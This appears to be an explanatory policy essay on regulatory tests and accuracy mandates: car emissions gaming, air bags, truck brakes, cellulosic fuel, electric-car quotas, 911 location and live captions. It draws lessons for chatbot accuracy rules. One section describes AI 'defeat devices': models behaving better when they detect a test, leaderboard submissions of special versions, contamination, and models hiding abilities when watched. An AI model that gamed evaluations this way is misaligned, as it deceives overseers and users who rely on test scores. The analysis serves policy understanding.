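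Carmakers paid the companies that tested their cars, and the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test cars. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes accounts of carmakers removing optional equipment, roof racks and side mirrors, taping over body seams, and over-inflating the tyres. Carmakers could also calibrate an engine to be especially efficient at the speeds used in the test.

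Reynaert and Sallee measured the result with fuel-card records from the Netherlands covering 266,000 drivers and 24 million usable visits to filling stations. They divided the fuel a driver bought by the distance driven since the last visit, then calculated how far this exceeded the official figure. The table gives the average gap by the year a car model came out, calculated from their regression without controls.

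| Year of release | Real fuel use above the official figure |
|---|---|
| 1998 or earlier | 12% |
| 2002 | 13% |
| 2005 | 16% |
| 2007 | 19% |
| 2008 | 21% |
| 2009 | 30% |
| 2010 | 34% |
| 2011 | 35% |
| 2012 | 47% |
| 2013 | 53% |
| 2014 | 54% |

About 65% of the official improvement since the rules arrived was false. The gap grew at all ten of the large brands that Reynaert and Sallee compared, and it still grew sharply after they accounted for car model, fuel type, month and distance driven.

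The timing makes gaming the most likely explanation, but every carmaker faced the rule at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so the trend in the gap is more reliable than its size. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) drew on a wider range of drivers and found a smaller gap that followed the same pattern, rising from about 9% for cars sold in 2001 to 42% for those sold in 2015.

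### Who gained and who lost

Most of the promised reductions in carbon dioxide emissions did not happen. Valuing carbon dioxide at $40 a tonne, Reynaert and Sallee estimate the shortfall at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. The effect on car buyers is less obvious. False fuel-economy figures lead some people to choose the wrong car, but gaming the tests also saves carmakers money on compliance, and they pass on some of the savings through lower prices.

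Reynaert and Sallee simulated both effects in the Dutch market of 2007. They assumed that a rule required a 5% cut in official emissions, that carmakers faked the whole cut, and that buyers believed the figures. The table shows the result in euros per household, compared with a market where carmakers were honest.

| What honest carmakers would have done | Loss from choosing the wrong car | Effect of prices | Net effect on buyers |
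|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there was no rule | −17 | −7 | −24 |
| Changed prices to sell more efficient cars | −17 | +232 | +215 |
| Added technology that cost about as much as it saved in fuel | −17 | +90 | +73 |
| Added technology that cost less than it saved in fuel | −17 | −358 | −375 |

With a rule in place, buyers usually came out ahead even though the carmakers fooled them. The last row is the exception. If honest compliance would have made cars cheaper to run while adding little to their price, gaming deprived buyers of those savings. These figures leave out the harm from pollution, and they depend heavily on the cost of honest compliance, which nobody knows very precisely.

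The result probably doesn't apply well to chatbots. Many people use them for free, so the provider has no price to cut, and the person who relies on a false answer is often the one harmed. A provider that faked its chatbot's accuracy would deprive users of something they wanted, which is closer to the last row than to the second.

The simulations also show how gaming spreads. A carmaker that gamed alone raised its profits by 20% without a rule and by 38% with one. One that stayed honest while all the others gamed lost 10% of its profits without a rule and 16% with one. A legal threshold can therefore pressure firms to cheat when they would rather not, particularly if their competitors seem to be getting away with it.

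### Measuring cars on the road after 2017

The EU was already preparing road tests for nitrogen oxides before the Volkswagen scandal, as the ICCT (2014) noted in a study of 15 diesel cars. From 2017, new types of car had to pass a road test using portable equipment. The EU kept a laboratory test for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide, but began replacing the old procedure with a more realistic one the same year. The ICCT (2015) had predicted that the new procedure would roughly halve the gap between laboratory and real-world results but might contain new loopholes.

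Both predictions proved fairly accurate. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used fuel records that drivers had uploaded to a German website. In those records, the gap peaked at about 37% for cars registered in 2016 and fell to 11% to 12% for those registered from 2021 to 2023. It has been rising slowly again under the new test.

Since 2021 new cars have also had to carry meters that record all the fuel they use and the distance they travel. Because the meters cover a car's whole life, a carmaker cannot game them by making the car perform differently during a test. The gap measured by the meters in about eight million cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, was 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. That is higher than the website's figure, possibly because people who log their fuel tend to drive more economically.

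Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a rechargeable battery or fuel, were far worse. Díaz and colleagues found that those registered in 2023 emitted about five times the official amount of carbon dioxide. The main reason is that the official calculation assumes people drive on electricity much more than they do. For cars registered in 2024, the ratio was six, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport, but its figures of 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official tests come from the EU's own data.

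Better measurement has exposed the gap between laboratory and real emissions but has not yet closed it, because carmakers' compliance is still judged by the laboratory figure. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars with engines fell by 16%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their real emissions fell by 1%. The European Commission must assess a mechanism that would adjust each carmaker's results from 2030 if the gap grows. The EU also plans to correct the assumption about plug-in hybrids in 2027, but T&E reported in September 2026 that carmakers were lobbying to cancel the correction.

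### Defeat devices in AI

AI models also take fixed tests, and the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara has borrowed the legal term for the ways they can go wrong. According to Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, a model has a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

- Detection: some feature of the input, π, is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
- A concealed change: the model's output differs depending on π, and neither the model nor its operator discloses this.
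- A favourable gap: the model's average score on the test's stated criterion is higher in tests than in ordinary use, or E_test[score] − E_use[score] ≥ Δ, with Δ above zero.

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when they look like an exam and 80% correctly in ordinary conversation, and the exam format itself causes the difference. Δ is then 15 percentage points. A model that openly refuses a dangerous request has no defeat device, because it conceals nothing. Ferrara also excludes a model that simply does worse on unfamiliar questions.

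The definition doesn't really achieve that second exclusion. If ordinary questions were longer than test questions, and a model handled long questions badly, length would separate tests from ordinary use, nobody would have disclosed its effect, and the scores would differ. That would meet all three conditions even though the model had nothing like Volkswagen's software. A regulator using the definition would need another way to tell whether a model was responding to being tested or was simply worse at some questions.

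The definition does not require intent. An engineer may have built the behaviour in, or the model may have learned it in training because it earned higher scores. The difference matters legally because the criminal case against Volkswagen rested on people who knew about the software and lied. If a model learned the behaviour on its own, there might be no lie to prosecute. Ferrara favours strict liability for devices that someone engineered, but leaves open how the law should treat those that models learned in training.

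In the clearest AI example, the model did not have to detect the test. In April 2025 Meta submitted a chat model called Llama 4 Maverick Experimental to LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. It briefly ranked second, but the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. Ferrara counts this as a defeat device, treating the routing of the leaderboard's questions to a special version as the detection. That uses the term loosely, since neither model changed its behaviour, but the effect on anyone relying on the ranking was much the same.

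Test questions can also leak into training data, because benchmarks circulate online and developers collect enormous amounts of online text. The model may then memorise the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it is often unintentional. A model that would otherwise score 70% will score 76% if a fifth of the questions leak and it gets all of those right. Developers can look for leaks by planting distinctive strings in a test and checking whether a model reproduces them, or by rewording the questions and seeing whether its score drops.

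Models can often recognise that they are being evaluated, even when nobody has told them.

### Passing a factuality test while misleading users

The simplest way for a provider to pass the test would be to submit a separate version. It could set its model to abstain whenever it was unsure, submit it for approval, and then offer the public the same model with a setting that answers everything, which feels more helpful. A rule that the tested version must be the one on sale would make this plainly illegal, and regulators could check by buying access as ordinary customers.

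Contamination would also raise a model's test score, but only for the facts in the test. A leaked test adds extra copies of those facts to the training data, so a model might learn the birthdays in the test and still guess everyone else's. A regulator would find contamination harder to punish than a special version made for the test, since the provider might not know about it.

A model that recognised it was being tested could abstain more during the test and guess more afterwards. This is the closest parallel to Volkswagen, and a rule about submitting the right version would not catch it, because the developer would have complied. But there is little evidence that models do this with factual questions. The examples of unprompted behaviour that Ferrara relies on most involve models that hide abilities or comply with harmful requests depending on who seems to be watching. Ferrara reviews other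 people's experiments rather than reporting new ones.

A factuality score could mislead users even if nobody cheated. The official figures for plug-in hybrids were inaccurate mainly because of an assumption about how people drive, and a factuality test contains a similar assumption about what people ask. A model might do very well on short questions with one agreed answer and still often make mistakes when asked to compare two pensions or explain a letter from a landlord.

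## Mandates that industry could not meet on time

Carmakers met the 1970 exhaust limits late, with the catalytic converter. Four other American mandates had worse results. Industry delivered much of what three of them required, but about twenty years late or more, and has never come close to meeting the fourth. The causes included a crash dummy that gave inconsistent results, a brake system that broke down on the road, fines on the wrong companies, and batteries that were too heavy and expensive.

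### Air bags and the crash dummy

Around 1970, only 20% to 30% of Americans used the lap belts in their cars, and 1% to 5% used a lap and shoulder belt together. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore wanted passive protection, which works without the occupant doing anything, and the air bag was the obvious choice.

In July 1969 the agency proposed requiring such protection by January 1972. After several postponements, its rule gave carmakers until 15 August 1975 to protect every occupant passively. Under this performance standard, a car carrying test dummies would hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, and the readings from the dummies had to stay within set injury limits. The standard also included side-impact and rollover tests.

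Chrysler, Ford and other carmakers argued in court that the agency could require only devices that were ready to install. Judge Peck (1972) rejected this in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*. If the agency had to wait for finished devices, he reasoned, it could never require an improvement that carmakers had not already chosen to make. He concluded that the agency could demand performance that carmakers would reach only by putting more resources into safety than they otherwise would, as long as it did not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. Peck thought air bags were close enough to ready, partly because General Motors had announced in 1970 that it planned to make passive protection standard on all its 1975 cars.

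The carmakers also argued that belts protected people better. They had a good case when people wore the belts. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 miles per hour. But most people didn't wear belts, so Peck left the choice to the agency.

The carmakers won their challenge to the test dummy. The 1966 law behind the rule required standards in "objective terms". Peck took this to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, that a rational procedure must settle clearly whether the car complies, and that the decision must rest on instrument readings instead of human opinion. The agency's dummy could have a stiff neck or a floppy one, which changed the force on its head. Two dummies could both meet the chest specification and still give very different readings. The engineering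 committee responsible for the specification had warned that the specification was only a guide.

NHTSA admitted that the specification was incomplete and promised a better one. It also said it would not penalise a carmaker if a difference between dummies explained a failed test. Peck gave this assurance little weight, because officials would have to judge whether the dummy was to blame. He held that the agency could require carmakers to invent a safety device, but not to invent the means of measuring it at the same time. He struck out the dummy specification and told the agency to delay the deadline until a reasonable time after it had issued a better one. He also told it to reconsider the rule for convertibles, since a soft-top car could never pass the rollover test.

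Judge Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" meant only measurable, so the agency could set the injury limits first and refine the dummy later. He warned that the decision would postpone air bags indefinitely.

He was right that air bags would take a long time, but the test dummy caused only the first delay, and NHTSA specified a more consistent one in 1973. Politics caused most of the rest. A later court wrote in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* that the rule "foundered both in the courts and in Congress". Before 1975, carmakers could meet the rule with a seat belt that stopped the engine from starting until the driver fastened it. Drivers hated these belts, and in 1974 Congress barred the agency from requiring them. The government adopted another passive-protection rule, cancelled it in 1981, and lost in the Supreme Court over the cancellation in 1983.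 Front air bags became compulsory in all new cars with the 1998 model year.

Peck was interpreting one statute, and a law on AI could define its tests differently. But his definition would be hard to apply to a test of chatbots, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and deciding whether a long answer is misleading takes judgement. A test made up of short questions with one agreed answer would come closest to meeting it.

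### Truck brakes that failed in service

Heavy trucks take much longer to stop than cars, which makes it dangerous for them to share a road. In 1970 NHTSA proposed requiring trucks travelling at 60 miles per hour on a dry road to stop within 217 feet, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking their wheels for more than a moment. The agency then repeatedly increased the permitted distance, as Judge Ely (1978) recounted in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*.

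| Agency's decision | Stopping distance from 60 mph | Start date for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| June 1970 (proposal) | 217 feet | January 1972 |
| 1971 | 245 feet | January 1973 |
| February 1972 | 245 feet | September 1974 |
| May 1974 | 258 feet | March 1975 |
| 1976 | 293 feet | already in force |

To comply, manufacturers fitted stronger front brakes and antilock systems. In an antilock system, a small computer on each axle senses when a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake so the tyre can grip again. NHTSA insisted that it did not require antilock, but Ely found that in practice manufacturers could not comply without it. The system added $1,200 to $1,500 to the cost of a truck.

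Some cars and aircraft already had antilock brakes, and some trucks met the stopping distances easily. The serious problems began with mass production, when manufacturers had to combine many new components at once. One company told the agency that it had introduced 40,000 new part numbers. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lights stayed dark when the system was broken, while others flashed constantly until drivers disconnected them. When Greyhound's new buses arrived, the company disconnected their antilock systems.

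The trucking company Consolidated Freightways spot-checked its new trailers and found that 65% of the antilock devices were malfunctioning. A check by General Motors found 59% not working, and a second survey by Consolidated Freightways in March 1976 found faults in 48% of trailers. These checks covered few vehicles, so the percentages are rough, but even a much lower rate would have been alarming. When the antilock system failed, the stronger front brakes could lock the wheels, pull the truck to one side or make it jackknife, so a truck that met the new standard could be more dangerous than an old one.

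NHTSA had little evidence to answer these complaints. It told the court in July 1976 that it had done no compliance testing since the rule took effect more than a year earlier. It had tested three tractor-trailers with the new equipment in the summer of 1975, but most of the faults appeared only after trucks had been in use. Ely therefore struck down the required stopping distances from 60 miles per hour until the agency had better evidence that the new systems were reliable on the road.

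Ely also found fault with the test. It specified how slippery the road should be, using a number based on a tyre that was no longer made and a formula that contained a mathematical error. Ely held that the test was objective under Peck's definition, since repeating it under identical conditions would give identical results. But he found it impracticable because the grip of a road surface changes with time and use, so a manufacturer could be sure of passing only by building brakes better than the rule required. NHTSA said it would test on a grippier surface to allow for this, but Ely wanted the allowance written into the rule. He also wanted the agency to specify a cheaper way to show compliance for small firms that turn a bare chassis into a finished vehicle, such as a dump truck, because they could not afford to road-test each one.

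Much of the standard survived, as Levin (1978) explained for NHTSA in an *FMVSS Interpretation* letter to a trailer manufacturer. The stopping distances returned seventeen years later with NHTSA's *Stopping Distance Requirements for Vehicles Equipped With Air Brake Systems* (1995), and a companion rule required antilock brakes. The new distances were initially lenient, at 280 feet for buses and 310 for single-unit trucks. NHTSA's *Air Brake Systems* rule (2009) required most heavy tractors, the front units that pull trailers, to stop within 250 feet, slightly stricter than the 258 feet the agency had required in 1974.

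The target was therefore achievable, and the deadline was the main problem. A working prototype had shown that antilock brakes could stop a truck, but not that thousands of mass-produced units would keep working in the rain and with poor maintenance. A long trial on a few hundred trucks would probably have exposed the faults before every manufacturer had to fit the system.

A similar problem could arise with chatbots. Suppose a provider added a program that checked each answer against reliable sources, and then let the model guess more freely, expecting the checker to catch its mistakes. If the checker failed without anyone noticing, users would get more false answers than they did before it was added.

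### Fuel that nobody was making

In 2007 Congress required American transport fuel to contain rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plant material such as switchgrass and farm waste. The biofuel's greenhouse gas emissions, from production to use, had to be at least 60% lower than those of the petrol or diesel it replaced. Nobody was producing the fuel on a commercial scale, but the law required 100 million gallons in 2010 and 16 billion in 2022.

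If the EPA expected production to fall short in a given year, Congress required it to lower that year's mandate to the amount it expected. The table's volumes come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026), and its figures for the credits that producers generated come from the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*. Each credit represents fuel with the energy of one gallon of ethanol. The zero for 2010 comes from the court case discussed below.

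| Year | Volume in the 2007 law (million gallons) | EPA's final requirement | Credits generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |

The close match between the last two columns does not show that the mandate succeeded. The EPA issued its final requirement for 2014 in November 2015 and the one for 2020 in July 2022, when it could only record what the industry had already produced.

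Even the growth after 2013 is misleading. In 2014 the EPA changed its rules so that compressed or liquefied gas made from biogas, which comes from places such as landfills and sewage works, could count as cellulosic fuel. By 2022 this gas accounted for 99% of cellulosic credits, according to the EIA's *New Renewable Fuel Standard volume targets facilitate renewable natural gas production* (2023). Everything else, including the liquid fuel that Congress mainly wanted, came to about 7 million gallons, less than one two-thousandth of the 16 billion gallons in the law. A trade-press report on EPA data (Krueger, 2023) gave a lower 2022 total of 609 million credits, but on either figure the industry produced only about 4% of that volume.

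The change let the programme meet its reduced targets with a fuel that was much easier to make, though nobody cheated and replacing fossil gas with gas from waste has value. A regulator of chatbots could similarly add easy questions to a test until most models passed.

The dispute over who should pay for the shortfall reached court in 2012. Oil refiners and importers had to buy the required fuel or face fines, even though other companies were supposed to make it. The EPA had predicted production of 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011, but the industry produced none in either year. For 2012 the EPA predicted 8.7 million, while the government's energy statisticians expected 6.9 million. The EPA said it had weighed the uncertainty against its aim of promoting growth in the industry.

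Judge Williams (2013) held in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the EPA had to predict what would actually happen, without favoring an optimistic answer. He accepted that agencies could force industry to develop technology, and cited earlier cases in which courts had let them, but in those cases the government had put pressure on the firms with the relevant expertise. He summed up the EPA's message to cellulosic fuel producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were refiners, who were not the firms with expertise in making the fuel.

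The objection is strong but not quite complete. A refiner facing a fine will pay a high price for the fuel, which should attract producers and investors, and a large refiner could finance a plant itself. But the annual reductions weakened this incentive, because refiners knew the requirement would fall if nobody built enough plants. Without the reductions, though, they would have paid fines for failing to buy fuel that did not exist.

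The EPA ended up with no cellulosic biofuel requirement for 2011 or 2012, according to its *Renewable Fuel Annual Standards* page. It later granted refiners' petitions to reconsider the 2013 figure. Since 2023 it has set the volumes itself. In March 2026 it cut the 2025 requirement from 1.38 billion gallons to 1.21 billion because production had again fallen short, and it set the 2027 requirement at 1.43 billion, according to the EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026). The 2027 requirement is less than a tenth of what Congress had wanted by 2022.

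The technology was the main obstacle, but the Congressional Research Service also lists limited infrastructure, limited federal support and the time the EPA took to approve new ways of making fuel. Penalising refiners did nothing to remove these problems. A law that fined hospitals for using inaccurate chatbots would have a similar weakness, because hospitals could not improve the underlying model, though they could switch to a better chatbot or stop using one.

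### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers in the state to make cars with no exhaust emissions 2% of their new-car sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. General Motors had shown a promising prototype that January, but its lead-acid batteries were heavy and gave it a short range.

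In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, after an expert panel advised that better batteries would not be ready. In exchange, carmakers agreed to put a limited number of electric cars on the road as a demonstration. The board kept the 10% quota for 2003 but gradually allowed other cars to count toward it, including very clean petrol cars and later hybrids. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued over the 2001 version and won a federal injunction in 2002. The next version, adopted in 2003, delayed the start to 2005 and allowed carmakers to meet much of their obligation without selling any battery-electric cars.

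Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the mandate a good example of overreach and, citing other research, says it led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little new vehicle development. He argues that firms innovate in response to regulation only if they see a promising way to reduce compliance costs to a reasonable level. Otherwise they respond in other ways, such as fighting the rule. In the 1990s a carmaker could build an electric car, as General Motors did with the EV1, but could not see how to sell one at a profit.

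Supporters of the mandate say that it prepared the way for the later market. It kept engineers working on electric cars when there was almost no demand for them, and it let companies that exceeded their quota sell credits to those that fell short. Without these sales, Tesla would have made a loss in the 2013 quarter when it reported its first profit. The carmakers under pressure could build electric cars themselves, and their payments went to a competitor that was already doing so, whereas refiners were much less able to make cellulosic fuel.

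California's electric-car mandate failed on its original schedule. Battery-electric cars did not reach a tenth of the state's new-car sales until the early 2020s, almost twenty years late. The lithium-ion batteries that made them practical first became cheap and reliable in laptops and other portable electronics, independently of the mandate. The mandate's credits probably helped Tesla survive long enough to use those batteries, but no one knows how much later the market would have developed without the credits.

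As zero-emission cars improved, California raised its quotas. Rules adopted in 2012 aimed for about 15% of new cars to be zero-emission by 2025. Rules adopted in 2022 required 35% for the 2026 model year and 100% by 2035, though some plug-in hybrids counted. By then the main threat to the quotas was political. Federal law lets California set its own vehicle emission rules only if the EPA grants a waiver, and in June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress revoking the waiver for the 2022 rules. California sued the same day.

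The EPA then tried to send more of California's vehicle rules to Congress for possible repeal. On 2 September 2026 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, blocked the attempt (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Congress had been using a procedure that generally allows it to cancel agency rules but not decisions in individual cases. The EPA had long treated California's waivers as individual decisions but had now relabelled them as rules. Howell called its defence of the change "mind-numbing word calisthenics" and found that California would probably win (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*).

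The injunction is preliminary, and stopping the EPA from sending waivers to Congress does not by itself restore a waiver that Congress has already revoked. Carmakers planning for 2035 therefore don't know whether the quota will exist. According to Hart, one condition that favours innovation is a low risk that higher authorities will force a regulator to relax its rules. California's regulator has rarely had that security, and a state that set its own accuracy threshold for chatbots might not have it either.

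## Numerical accuracy rules for emergency-call location and live captions

Regulators have already set minimum accuracy levels for two information services. Mobile carriers in the United States must tell emergency call centres where callers are, and broadcasters in Canada must caption live speech for viewers who are deaf or hard of hearing. An accuracy threshold for chatbots would be more like these rules than like limits on exhaust or stopping distances. Companies now report complying with both rules, partly because of how the regulators count errors.

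### Locating emergency callers

People who call 911 from a mobile phone may not know where they are or may be unable to speak. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered carriers to locate mobile 911 callers to within 125 metres in 67% of cases by October 2001. In 1999 it replaced that figure with separate limits for two methods. If the phone worked out its own position, usually by GPS, the estimate had to be within 50 metres for 67% of calls and 150 metres for 95%. If the network located the phone, the limits were 100 and 300 metres. The rule covered only outdoor calls and did not cover vertical location, according to CommLawBlog's *With widespread cooperation, Commission looks to improve accuracy, reliability of E911 location* (2015).

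The FCC then made it harder for carriers to hide poor results in an average. *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2010), one of several FCC orders with that title, required carriers to meet the limits within each county or call centre's area. A later order moved all carriers to the stricter GPS-based limits by 2019, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC approves 911 location-accuracy order*.

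By then many people were calling from indoors, where GPS works badly. The FCC (2014) proposed requiring carriers to locate 67% of indoor callers to within 50 metres in two years and 80% in five. The four largest carriers and two public-safety organisations negotiated an alternative, and the FCC's 2015 order largely followed it. Nationwide carriers had to provide either a position accurate to within 50 metres or a usable address for a rising share of calls.

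| Deadline | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | 40% |
| April 2018 | 50% |
| April 2020 | 70% |
| April 2021 | 80% |

The final percentage matched the proposal, but it now applied to all calls, not just indoor ones. Suppose 40% of calls come from outdoors and a carrier locates 95% of those correctly. To reach 80% overall, it then needs to locate only 70% of indoor callers, and to meet the first deadline, about 3%. Even so, the wireless consultant Andy Seybold (2015) warned carriers in *Location, Location, Location* that they might miss the targets.

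### Finding the right floor

The 2015 order also required carriers to report height in the largest cities, but the FCC waited for test results before choosing a limit on the error. In 2018 the industry proposed allowing errors of up to five metres for 80% of calls. The FCC's next order (2020) set the limit at three metres. A storey is roughly three metres high, so a measurement within the limit can still be one floor off. The 80% covers only calls from phones that can measure height, much as a model's error rate among answers leaves out the questions it declines.

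A carrier usually cannot check where a real caller was. The FCC therefore requires it to validate its technology in an independent test bed, where engineers call from known positions in buildings and compare those positions with the reported locations. Carriers also report which technologies they used for real 911 calls in six cities. When a carrier certifies that it meets the height limit for 80% of emergency calls, it is relying on the test results, because it has not measured the error on the real calls.

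The largest carriers, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, had until April 2021 to meet the height limit in the 25 biggest markets. In 2020 the FCC refused their requests to weaken or delay the limit. In February 2021 they asked for waivers, partly because the pandemic had stopped testing inside buildings. The FCC investigated and settled with all three that June. Each paid $100,000 and got an extra year to meet the limit, but had to start sending height information to call centres nationwide within seven days, according to the FCC's announcement.

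The payments were trivial for companies of that size, but the order to start sending the data was significant. If carriers could begin within a week, much of the technology must already have been in place, and the settlements forced them to use it.

Testing resumed in December 2021 and continued until May 2022. On 2 June the three carriers certified that they had met the limit as of 3 April, and the industry submitted its test summary with a request for confidentiality. A smaller carrier, DISH, later admitted launching a new voice service in major markets without any vertical location technology. It also paid $100,000, in November 2024.

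### Meeting the number without helping the dispatcher

Carriers report height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface. To work out the floor, a dispatcher has to know the height of the ground beneath the building and estimate the height of each storey. Few call centres have the resources even to explore using the figures, according to their professional association, APCO. The carriers certified that the height information met the standard, but three years later the FCC accepted in its 2025 proposal that it is often too imprecise or too awkward to act on.

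The proposal would require carriers to give height above the ground as well, and it leaves open whether they should have to estimate the floor. It would also stop them averaging test results across different kinds of area. At present, a technology that succeeded on 60% of calls in dense city centres and 85% elsewhere could reach 80% overall if a fifth of calls came from city centres. City centres have the most tall buildings, so the average could hide failure where height matters most. Public-safety groups would gain the right to see the test data and challenge the results.

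Call centres would much rather have a street address with a floor and apartment number. Carriers had agreed to build a national database of Wi-Fi hotspots and beacons that could supply one, but abandoned it in 2020, citing problems with testing and too little participation by other companies. Since 2022 they have had to provide such an address whenever technically feasible. APCO wanted the FCC to require one for a minimum percentage of calls instead, but the FCC refused. In 2025 only a very small share of calls still came with a full address. A minimum percentage might have pushed carriers harder, but it might also have required a database that nobody knew how to complete.

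### The rule or the phones

The FCC credits significant improvements in locating 911 callers since 2015 to both its rules and the location systems Apple and Google build into phones. These systems combine GPS with signals such as nearby Wi-Fi networks. Among the three nationwide carriers, the share of 911 calls located by such systems rose from 17% in 2017 to 80% in 2022.

The accuracy rules bind carriers, not Apple or Google. Both companies already wanted accurate positions for maps and other services. Google also launched its emergency system first in Britain and Estonia, so American law cannot have been its only reason for building it. Apple launched its system in 2015, the year of the FCC's order, so it is hard to tell whether the rule sped up the launch.

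Phone makers probably made most of the technical improvements in horizontal location, and they might have done so without the rule. The case that the rule made a difference is stronger for height, because carriers asked for more time and then began sending height data once the FCC insisted. Data on real calls can't be used to divide the credit more precisely, because they record which technology was used but not how far the reported position was from the true one.

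### Canada's 95% caption rule

Live captioners face a different difficulty: they have only seconds to turn speech into text. In 2012 the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) required English-language broadcasters to caption live programmes with at least 95% accuracy, averaged over each programme. The formula was

accuracy = (words − errors) / words × 100

where every substituted, missing or added word counted as one error. Broadcasters had to check two programmes a month.

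The English Language Broadcasters Group's *Report on Efforts to Improve the Quality of Closed Captioning* (2014) found that only 19% of 265 programmes had reached 95% accuracy. The quarterly share ranged from 10% to 26% over two years, with no upward trend, although broadcasters had pressed their captioning companies to improve. The median score was 91% for news, 87% for talk shows and 75% for sport.

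The broadcasters argued that trying to raise the score had often made captions worse. People sometimes speak faster than viewers can read, and captioners are trained to paraphrase when that happens. If they try to reproduce every word, they can fall behind and drop whole passages to catch up. In one of the broadcasters' examples, a presenter promised "a bit of something" for everyone and the captioner left out "a bit of". That counted as three errors, while leaving "not" out of "the water is not safe" would have counted as only one.

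Broadcasters had an interest in blaming the measure, and they chose which programmes to check. But they included sport when they could have raised their average by checking only news, which the rule allowed. A later study for deaf viewers, the *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024), also called the 2012 method "ineffective and unworkable". Scoring half an hour of television had initially taken up to 20 hours of staff time.

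The CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, reported in its *Call for comments on the English-language closed captioning quality standard* (2015) that it had received only a limited number of complaints about the accuracy of live captions since the rule began, but it doubted that these reflected viewers' overall experience. A system that relied on complaints would have missed most of the failures.

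The broadcasters themselves said that every English-language broadcaster was breaching its licence. The CRTC did not punish them. In *English-language closed captioning quality standard related to the accuracy rate* (2016), it found that they had made reasonable efforts and that the standard was measurable but "neither sufficiently effective nor achievable". It suspended the requirement until August 2019 while broadcasters, captioning companies and groups representing deaf and hard-of-hearing people tested a replacement. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, opposed leaving viewers without a binding standard in the meantime.

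### Weighting errors by their seriousness

The replacement was the NER model, which researchers at the University of Roehampton in London had developed for captions made with speech recognition. Its score is

NER score = (N − E − R) / N × 100

where N is the number of captioned words, including punctuation marks. E is the total deducted for edition errors, which arise when a captioner cuts or rephrases speech. R is the total for recognition errors, where the captioner or the software produces a wrong or garbled word. The CRTC's *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (2019) sets these deductions:

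| Difference from the speech | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase that keeps the full meaning | 0 |
| Missing detail | 0.25 |
| Wrong word that the viewer can easily correct | 0.25 |
| Missing main point | 0.5 |
| Wrong word that the viewer cannot understand | 0.5 |
| Clear statement that is false | 1 |

In the caption-scoring model, a false statement carries the largest penalty because the viewer cannot tell that anything is wrong. Hallucinations are harmful for the same reason, although weighting a chatbot's errors would raise further problems. The caption penalty does not depend on the importance of the subject, so it is the same for a false hockey score as for a false evacuation order.

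The CRTC expected broadcasters to reach 98 from September 2019 and required it from March 2020. The change of measure can reverse which segments pass. The table compares an invented segment with a real ten-minute one that TVO, Ontario's public educational channel, broadcast on 20 January 2025. The real figures come from TVO's compliance report (Reitsma, 2025). In the invented segment, the captions omit no words but get 25 wrong, and each mistake produces a clear but false statement. For simplicity, the invented segment has no punctuation.

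| | TVO | Invented segment |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 1,951 | 1,000 |
| Words captioned | 1,780 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy under the 2012 formula | 91.2% at most | 97.5% |
| Result against 95% | Fail | Pass |
| NER deductions | 13.75 | 25 |
| Words and punctuation counted for NER | 1,986 | 1,000 |
| NER score | 99.31 | 97.5 |
| Result against 98 | Pass | Fail |

The new measure gives the more sensible answer in both cases. But captions can score 98 with many false statements, because the score divides errors by words and a statement contains many words. With 1,986 words counted, TVO could have lost 39 points and still passed, which would allow 39 clear but false statements in ten minutes, or about four a minute. SOVO, a captioning company, told the CRTC that the scoring was too lenient and asked for 99. The CRTC kept 98, largely because other countries used it.

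Deciding whether a caption has lost a detail or the main point also takes judgement. During the trial, evaluators with three hours' training scored captions inconsistently. They became more consistent after the model's developer trained and certified them, so the CRTC made certification compulsory. This is a reasonable solution, but it doesn't produce the identical results that Judge Peck demanded from crash tests.

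### What broadcasters report now

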